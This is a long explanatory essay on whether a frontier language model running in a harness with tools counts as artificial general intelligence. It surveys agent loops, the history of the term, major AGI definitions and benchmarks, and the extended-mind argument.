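# Whether a frontier AI model with tools and a harness counts as artificial general intelligence

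## Models, harnesses and the term AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do, rather than a single task such as playing chess or recognizing speech. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people looking at the same AI disagree on whether it qualifies. Part of the disagreement comes from how companies now deploy large language models, the neural networks behind products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These networks take in text or images and produce text. Engineers build software around them, called a harness, that searches the web, runs programs, edits files and calls the network repeatedly, sometimes for hours. The combination can finish work that the network alone could only describe. Someone who asks whether "the AI" is generally intelligent may mean the network alone or the network with its harness.

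### What a model does in one call

The model is the trained network. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine which output follows from which input, and they stay fixed while people use it. A single use of the model is a call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens during a call in Codex, OpenAI's software for programming work. The text of the request becomes a sequence of tokens, integers that each point to an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates further tokens from this sequence, one after another, and the call ends once these are turned back into text.

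Every model has a context window, which caps the total number of input and output tokens in one call, so a very long document leaves less room for the answer. On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops, and it has no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages because software resends the entire conversation with each new one.

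### How a harness turns calls into an agent

That software is part of the harness, which is everything around the model that feeds it inputs, runs its tool calls, manages its memory and calls it again. Engineers also call this "scaffolding". Hugging Face prefers to distinguish the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from and "harness" for the code that runs the loop. But it acknowledges that products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, use "harness" for both. Developers now commonly define an agent as a model plus a harness.

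A tool is anything outside the weights that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a company database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model calls a tool by emitting a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as further input. The model receives a description of the tool and its results, but never its code. However, the weights can partly reflect the harness, because Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that use the exact request formats for common operations such as editing files or controlling a browser. Claude handles these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same thing.

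In Codex, the harness begins the loop by assembling a prompt from general instructions, the list of tools, notes on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and finally the user's request. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool request. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an example in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing software tests. Claude first requests a run of the tests, and three fail. It then requests the contents of two files. In the third round it requests an edit and another run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is plain text reporting the fix, so the loop ends.

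Current models also produce private reasoning before they reply, and the harness determines whether later calls include it. Codex sends the reasoning back in encrypted form with the next call, so the model can still use the plan behind its last step. If a harness instead discards the reasoning after every action, the model has a record of its past moves but not the reasoning behind them, and has to work out the situation again each time.

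The prompt grows with every round, and one request can set off hundreds of tool calls, so a long job will overrun the context window. A crude remedy is to cut off the oldest part of the history. Compaction instead replaces the history with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Claude Code has the model summarize its history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping stale tool output. It then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold, and carries forward some of the context in an encrypted item that users cannot read. Compaction can also help when the full history still fits, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

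Compaction loses some information, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that this may include detailed instructions from early in a conversation. It advises users to put lasting rules in a file. Agents can also keep their own files. In one demonstration, Claude played a Pokémon video game over thousands of steps, keeping tallies, maps and combat notes outside the context window and reading them back after each reset. Each new Claude Code session starts with an empty history, but the harness loads the opening portion of a saved memory file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. A harness may also give part of a job to a second agent with its own context window. That agent can work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

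### One office task, with and without the harness

Suppose an office manager wants someone to find a venue for a forty-person meeting next month, compare prices, and file the invoice when it comes.

Given that request in a single call, the bare model can list venues from its training data, estimate typical prices, and explain how to weigh a room that includes catering against one that does not. It has no access to current prices or availability, and the invoice does not exist yet. When the invoice arrives, the manager could paste it into a second call, along with the name of the venue she chose, and get back a formatted entry for the accounts, which she would have to file herself. She could also paste in search results and price lists, and the model would compare them well, but she would then be doing the harness's work by hand.

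The same weights are part of a different process when the model has a harness, a web browser, a code interpreter and a connection to a mailbox and accounts.

| Step | Model | Harness | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Receives the prompt | Joins instructions, tool list and request into a prompt | |
| Find a venue | Requests a search; picks candidates from the results | Passes the request on; adds the results to the prompt | Search engine returns pages |
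| Compare prices | Requests each venue's price page; writes a short program to total hire, catering and tax | Runs each request; compacts the history if it nears the limit | Browser fetches pages; interpreter computes the totals |
| Record the choice | Writes a note with the venue, price and reason | Saves the note outside the context window | File store holds the note |
| Pick up the job when the invoice arrives | Checks the invoice against the note | Opens a new session; loads the note and the invoice | Mailbox supplies the invoice |
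| File the invoice | Requests a new record with supplier, amount and date | Gets the manager's approval, then sends the request | Accounts database stores the record |
| Finish | Writes a closing message with no tool request | Ends the loop and shows the message | |

The model does the choosing and comparing. It also judges whether the invoice matches the price on the website, which is the part of the job a manager would least like to leave to a fixed script. But the model has no direct access to the accounts, and its closing message can be wrong about them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's report that it has booked a flight from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database.

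### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a nanotechnology conference in 1997. Gubrud was writing about arms races. He feared that factories and armies able to run without people would make a standoff between well-matched powers unstable, and he used the term for the machines that would run them. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in tasks such as organizing a mine or piloting an airplane.

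Gubrud also assumed that such a machine would have direct access to fast processors, databases and automated test benches, so he thought a machine that merely matched human intelligence would probably exceed human capability. When he wrote the first definition on record, then, he already had in mind a reasoner with tools. He had little reason in 1997 to say whether the tools counted as part of the intelligence, and he did not address the question.

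The people who made the term popular did not know his paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in 2002 or so he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities under the working title "Real AI". He thought that title too provocative and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him and who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard of Gubrud's earlier use only some years afterwards. He told much the same story to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Another researcher, Peter Voss, remembers it differently in an interview with Intel, as a decision that he, Goertzel and Legg made together. The accounts differ on who deserves the credit and agree on 2002. The book's own date is shakier, with Goertzel putting it at 2005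 and IBM at 2007. (Goertzel's memory for years does wobble: he places his first meeting with Gubrud at a 2010 conference in one telling and a 2009 conference in the other.)

The new name contrasted with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task. Goertzel dropped "Real AI" partly because narrow AI is real too. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea, but Goertzel and Pennachin saw two problems with the term. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed too dismissive of a program like the chess champion Deep Blue, and the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. "AGI" was meant to describe breadth of ability without making a claim about minds.

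The term AGI did not specify how much breadth a system needs. Goertzel calls the word "general" problematic, because every real system is better at some problems than others and generality comes in degrees. When he and Bruce Klein organized the first AGI workshop in 2006, and an annual conference from 2008, he also wanted to keep the goal separate from any particular approach to it. On that view, the term does not rule out a system assembled from a neural network, a search engine and file storage.

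### The question, and the choices inside it

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. The question is whether such a model, running in a specified harness with specified tools and permissions, performs the tasks in a definition of AGI as well and as reliably as the people the definition compares it to. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still answer differently, because the definitions leave five choices open.

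Whether a frontier model counts as AGI depends partly on whether the weights are judged alone or as part of a system that includes the harness and tools. Anthropic judges the system when it tests agents, since any such test measures the model and harness together. Changing the harness can greatly affect the result. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games in one harness and 38.3% in another.

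The comparison class is the group of people the system has to match, along with the tools and time they get. The group might be average adults, trained professionals or the best living specialists. In the venue task, a clerk without a browser, a telephone or the password for the accounts could not file the invoice either, so a test that allows the clerk but not the machine to use these tools needs some justification.

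Definitions of AGI also differ in the tasks they cover. A definition may require paid office work, every kind of thinking, or everything a person can do, including physical skills. These categories overlap. For example, finding a venue looks like office work until the manager wants someone to inspect the room in person.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend heavily on how reliable it must be. If a system succeeds at a task three times in four, and each try is independent, its chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, but its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.75³, about 42%. The first number matters to an employer who reads three drafts and keeps the best one, and the second matters to an employer who lets the system pay invoices unsupervised. Anthropic reports both kinds of score and leaves the choice between them to the needs of the product. A definition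 of AGI also needs to specify which kind of score matters, because saying only that a system "can" do a task leaves this open.

The last consideration is what access the system is assumed to have. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type, but the user's settings determine which commands need approval and which it may never run. When the harness blocks a request, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another route or reports that it could not continue. An agent without credentials for the accounts will fail to file an invoice, however capable its model is. A new employee whose login had not yet been set up would fail for the same reason, and her colleagues would not attribute the failure to a lack of intelligence. It is less clear whether the same reasoning applies to a system whose owner never intends to give it a login.

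## The main definitions of AGI and where they part

The best-known definitions of AGI differ on these five choices, and most leave at least one of them open. Under OpenAI's economic definition, AI qualifies as AGI if it outperforms people at most paid work. The others concern ability in a broader sense, but they differ on whether ability means the range of things a system can already do or how efficiently it learns to do something new.

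### Reward across every computable environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a measure of intelligence meant to apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. Shane Legg had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" a few years earlier. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, an idea drawn from experts' definitions of human intelligence. To make this precise, it models every situation as an agent and an environment that exchange symbols. The agent sends actions, and the environment returns observations, each with a reward between 0 and 1 for how well the agent is doing.

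In one of their examples, a player guesses each round how many of two coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout rule are the environment.

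Success at one game is weak evidence of general ability, so Legg and Hutter add up the agent's results over all possible games of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given the whole history of the exchange so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a similar rule for the next observation and reward.
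- E is the set of environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A long random string almost always has high complexity.
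- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in an environment's description, so an environment with a description ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. In intelligence tests, 10 counts as the right answer, and the weighting likewise favors agents that prefer simple explanations.

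The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue would score tiny overall because it would earn a high reward in chess and very little anywhere else. A crude learner that only tracks which action earned the most reward after each observation would outrank it. A similar learner that also stores its last two moves would score higher still, because it could do well in a game that rewards alternating between two buttons.

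Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent's internal workings, and even a person pressing buttons counts as an agent. If we draw the boundary around a model and its harness together, the saved notes, the code interpreter and the repeated calls are all part of the agent, π. Any extra reward they bring raises its score, just as two moves of memory did for the simple learner. If we draw the boundary around the weights alone, the harness becomes part of the environment. The formula works either way and does not settle where the boundary belongs.

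Nobody can use Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure to certify an AGI. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The scale also has no point that marks human level. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and they suspected that the human brain, which is largely specialized for human senses, might not do much better than some learning algorithms. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments. This matters because a different weighting could change how the same agents rank.

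### Percentiles of skilled adults

Legg later joined colleagues at Google DeepMind in a definition that does use people as the yardstick. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the framework usually known as the Levels of AGI, a grid with performance on one axis and generality on the other. They filled it in with examples from 2023:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
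|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models writing short essays | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
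| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

The thresholds are harder to reach than they look because the percentiles cover only "skilled" adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. For English writing, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. To count as general, a system must reach the threshold on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. These include metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or recognizing when to ask for help. A Competent AGI could therefore be superhuman at some tasks and weak at a few others. Morris and colleagues consider this level the closest match to what most earlier writers meant by AGI, and they place OpenAI's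 economic threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional.

The framework classifies systems by what they can do, regardless of how they work internally or whether anyone has deployed them. The latest version renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which is the main visible change. The entries in the general column still describe the models of September 2023, so "not yet achieved" is not evidence about the models of 2026. The label "Emerging AGI" has also caused confusion. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) says that Morris and colleagues consider current systems competent narrow AI and not AGI at any level, but their grid lists ChatGPT under Emerging AGI.

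A bigger difficulty is that Morris and colleagues provide no test for the grid and do not specify which tasks a system must pass, or what share of them. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. They also leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, for example, the useful comparison is a driver with modern safety aids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI on several criteria, gives the framework only partial credit for testability because it lacks a specified test.

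According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that the grid treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five degrees of generality instead, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are. Their approach seems right for current systems, because an agent that handles all the office work of one company but cannot follow a film is hard to classify as either narrow or general.

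In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a second Google DeepMind team, again including Morris and Legg, has since proposed a way to test systems. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give a system and people the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions and with the same tools. They would then plot where the system's results fall in the distribution of human results for each faculty.

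The comparison group has changed. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Most such adults have never drafted a contract, so a system can beat the group's median at legal knowledge more easily than it can beat the median lawyer. The new standard is stricter in another respect, because a score below the median in even one faculty counts as a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues set no pass mark for AGI, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems.

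### Ten abilities with equal weight

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's, and it scores real models against that standard. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on ability tests. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% signifies AGI.

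| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the capacity to keep learning from recent experience, for example by remembering a user's corrections and applying them later without being prompted. Retrieval includes avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. Many of the tests are easy for people. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to isolate basic abilities, because a system can sometimes complete a complex task with a workaround that hides a missing ability. The tests leave out physical skills and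 specialized job knowledge.

GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it was 57% of the way to AGI in effort or time. The equal weights were chosen for breadth, and the total hides GPT-5's zero for memory storage. Even if a harness with a good filing system had earned it all ten points for storage, the total would have been only 67%. The 100% requirement is also strict, since a well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing but still clearly have general intelligence. A score of 100% may therefore be good evidence that a system is AGI, but it is less convincing as a requirement for general intelligence.

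Official scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed the GPT-4 and GPT-5 results. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed early in 2026 that GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to benchmark. His guess was informed but untested, and OpenAI has since surpassed that model.

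### How efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that any list of skills measures the wrong thing. Skill is a product of intelligence, but developers who know the tasks in advance can also produce it by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some scope of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much practice it got) and how hard the tasks are to generalize to. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practice for the same time on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

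He also gives a formula for generalization difficulty:

GD = H(solution | practice solution) / H(solution)

H is what Legg and Hutter call K, the length of the shortest program. The denominator is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the final test. The numerator is the information needed to turn the shortest program that was perfect in practice into the program in the denominator. The difficulty is zero if the practice program already does well enough on the test, and close to one if little of it carries over. The formula has the same computability problem as the earlier measure, and Chollet offered it as a guide for designing benchmarks.

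Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's absolute scale and compares intelligence to physical fitness. People's results in running, swimming and climbing correlate, but no level of fitness would let a person function on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialized in the same way. People find near-optimal solutions to small puzzles about the shortest route through a set of points, but do much worse when asked for the longest. Chollet concludes that general intelligence comes in degrees and is always relative to a scope of tasks, and that researchers can currently test it meaningfully only within the human scope.

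The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has turned this into a threshold. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its latest benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence, because automating valuable work may only show how much training a developer has paid for. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Frontier systems scored below 1% in March 2026, but by September, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's. The system in OpenAI's harness has therefore closed the gap with humans, at least on these games. But the definition covers any skill, and the foundation intends to keep making new versions of the benchmark for whatever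 gaps remain.

Chollet distinguishes an intelligent system, which generates skill, from a skill program, which is a frozen ability at a particular task. In his example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and each trained network is a skill program. A language model with fixed weights resembles the trained network, although it is far broader. But Chollet also counts a program that looks at a new puzzle and writes code to solve it as an intelligent system. Forrester reports that GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games, and a model needs a code interpreter to write and use libraries this way. The harness can therefore arguably affect which of Chollet's two categories is being tested, as well as the score.

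According to The Decoder, he argues that if ordinary people can handle a new task without instructions or tools, AGI should not need special handholding or hand-crafted prompts. This argument applies most clearly to a harness that engineers have tailored to the task, and is weaker against a general-purpose harness written before anyone had seen the task.

### The argument from accumulated evidence

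The claim that language models already are AGI goes back at least to 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made it on the basis of the models' breadth. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth without reliable performance was not enough. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in the journal *Nature*, revived the claim with much stronger performance to point to. They do not propose a test or a score. Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. It runs roughly as follows:

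1. Individual humans have general intelligence, though in different degrees and with different strengths. A child has it, and so did Einstein.
2. General intelligence consists of breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with real depth within them. Any exact threshold is arbitrary, but there are clear cases. People have it, and a pocket calculator does not.
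3. It does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability. No individual person is perfect or universal, and the human brain is only one possible design.
4. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the basis of behavior, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same kind of evidence should be enough for a machine.
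5. The evidence forms a cascade of increasingly demanding tiers, and frontier language models have passed those that an ordinary intelligent person could be asked to pass.
6. Rival explanations do worse. Critics who regard the models as recombining their training data keep predicting failure just beyond whatever the models can currently do, and have to retreat after each success.
7. So, insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

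Johnson, writing for the University of California, where all four authors work, describes the tiers in the fifth premise. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. Another group at the university found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, and the authors do not make it a condition for AGI because hardly any humans reach it.

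Some critics reject the fourth premise's reliance on behavior. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to any typed input without being intelligent. This shows that behavior cannot guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need intelligence only to be the best explanation of the behavior, and nobody thinks that a language model is such a table. Maudlin's other point is harder to answer. He says that an inference to the best explanation should use all the relevant evidence, including how the system came about. For example, we learn more from a person's answer if we know that the person had no phone. By the same reasoning, an answer that a model found through a search engine is weaker evidence of the model's intelligence than one it worked out itself.

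In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. He writes that nobody fully understands how human minds work, and that there is no competing explanation for what people do. For language models, he considers statistical optimization of token prediction a sufficient explanation, without reference to intelligence. But that description fits GPT-4 and GPT-5 equally well, so it cannot explain why GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci is right that knowledge of the mechanism counts as evidence, but it is doubtful that anyone yet knows enough about it to make intelligence an unnecessary hypothesis.

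*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025), revised after the *Nature* piece appeared, challenges the fifth premise. It argues that a cascade of tests can establish general intelligence only if each tier measures the capacity it is supposed to measure. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because it never met the material, and it may pass because the answers were in its training data. The paper's main example, ARC-AGI-2, is now weaker. Systems that had mastered the previous benchmark scored in the low single digits on it, but GPT-6 Astra has since almost completed the successor to ARC-AGI-2.

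I think the general point nevertheless survives, and it is the most damaging of the replies.

Exams are a useful guide to people's general ability because human abilities tend to go together, as Chollet notes of intelligence tests generally. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember last week's meeting. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so its success on tested abilities is a much poorer guide to its untested ones. Chen and colleagues can reply that general intelligence is compatible with uneven abilities, as it is in people. But they would then need evidence other than the exam results that the missing abilities are not core ones.

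Other critics find it unclear what general intelligence means. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues informally define it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favor of humans, even though their own definition already sets a human standard. Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues answer that an oracle which speaks only when asked could still be intelligent, but Conner thinks such a disputed question needs a fuller argument. He also suspects them of shifting from general intelligence to mere intelligence when they argue that a body isn't necessary because people would call a disembodied alien intelligent. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether human-level intelligence is one thing. If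 it is a mix of related abilities, the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

Chen and colleagues disagree most sharply with Chollet. They answer the objection that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. For Chollet, if both players started with the same knowledge and practiced the same amount each year, the one who took a single year is more intelligent. Further benchmark results would not settle this, because both sides would accept the results but still disagree about what they measured.

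### The definitions side by side

In the table, "silent" means the definition has no rule on the point. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which leaves much unspecified.

| Definition | What is judged | Against whom | Are tools allowed? | Do physical tasks count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Anything that turns a history of observations into actions | Nobody; the scale is absolute | Silent, but everything on the agent's side counts | Silent; any computable environment counts |
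| Morris and colleagues | An AI system's capabilities | Adults who have the skill, by percentile | Left open for the human side | Not required |
| Burnell and colleagues | The whole system, with its built-in tools | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Depends on the test; people get the same tools | Motor control is on the list of abilities |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI's score on ten abilities | A well-educated adult | Tests target the underlying ability, not workarounds | No |
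| *ARC-AGI-3*, following Chollet | How efficiently a system acquires skills | Humans meeting the same task for the first time | Internal tool calls are free; only moves in the game count | Silent; "any skill" would include them if read literally |
| Chen and colleagues | Large language models | Individual humans, not the best in each field | Silent | No |
| OpenAI's charter | "Highly autonomous systems" | Humans, not further specified | Silent | Silent; Morris and colleagues infer that they do not |

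## Whether the model or the whole system is being judged

Most of the definitions in the table don't clearly define what "the system" includes. Burnell and colleagues give three reasons for testing all of it, including built-in tools. Developers often keep the inner workings of their products secret, the parts may be hard to separate even for someone with full access, and a score for the weights alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs with its tools. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests that put written questions to a bare model. The answers may not predict how the agent behaves, because a harness gives the model far more, and more complex, input than a questionnaire does and stands between the model and the outside world. The paper describes its evidence as preliminary.

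Someone could accept all of this and still hold that the intelligence is, strictly speaking, in the model's weights. The argument that people also think with tools is harder to dismiss.

### People and their tools

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, compares testing a current model without tools to testing a literate person's intelligence without letting them write. In his account, most of what sets human thinking apart, including mathematics, writing and science, appeared after the brain had more or less stopped evolving. People became better thinkers by accumulating notations, institutions and ways of storing information. He argues that benchmarks used to compare AI with people should let the people use their usual tools as well. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the individual and the tools together.

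His statistical evidence for this is weaker. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, one common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks. Among models from the following six months, it explained 77%, and he attributes part of the drop to models handing routine work to tools. But each figure is based on seven models, and he describes the benchmarks as tests of models without tools, so the scores cannot show that models handed work to tools.

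A reader commenting on Todd's essay argues that defining AGI by comparison with human ability is arbitrary unless the definition also specifies the tools and time allowed. The reader notes that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with the software package Mathematica.

Some recent benchmarks fix the conditions under which their human participants work. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems plan and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers with experience in the relevant fields. They had the same computing budget, time and AI programmer (Claude Opus 4.8) as the systems, but no AI help with the skills under test. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which models build AI agents for business tasks, was more permissive and let its human participants use Claude Code. Its agent did worse than the better of two participants on most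 tasks. Because those participants had help from a strong AI model, the result does not show that the agent does worse than people working without one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to report how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access or specialist software.

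Giving both sides the same tools makes a comparison fair, but it does not show that tools make either side more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues concede that, under their approach, a model is credited with more intelligence when it has a better harness. This is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. How absurd that conclusion seems depends on whether a tool can be part of thinking.

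### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that a tool can be part of a mind comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Clark and Chalmers imagine a person judging whether shapes on a screen would fit into sockets. She might turn the shapes in her head, press a button that turns them on the screen, or, in a science-fiction version, use a brain implant that turns them as fast as the button does. Turning a shape with the implant seems to be thinking, and the button performs the same computation. Tetris players already have the first two options. Turning a shape with the button takes them about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place.

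The idea behind these cases is known as the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the outside world is part of a cognitive process if it works in a way that we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers extend this from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory, and in their view Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry explains his behavior in the same way that her memory explains hers. Four features of the case support this:

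1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They are unsure whether the fourth is necessary.

Parts of a harness meet these conditions fairly well. A coding agent's saved notes load at the start of every session, and the agent normally acts on them without checking. The web does not meet the conditions. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail on several counts for most people, and a good agent would not believe every page it fetched. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the same obstacle when a person relies on a language model. A careful user checks the output, so the model fails the condition of automatic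 endorsement, and the paper prefers to call it an "extender", a looser category proposed by Hernández-Orallo and Vold. If we apply the conditions strictly, then, the mind includes some of the harness, such as the agent's own notes, but excludes its search results.

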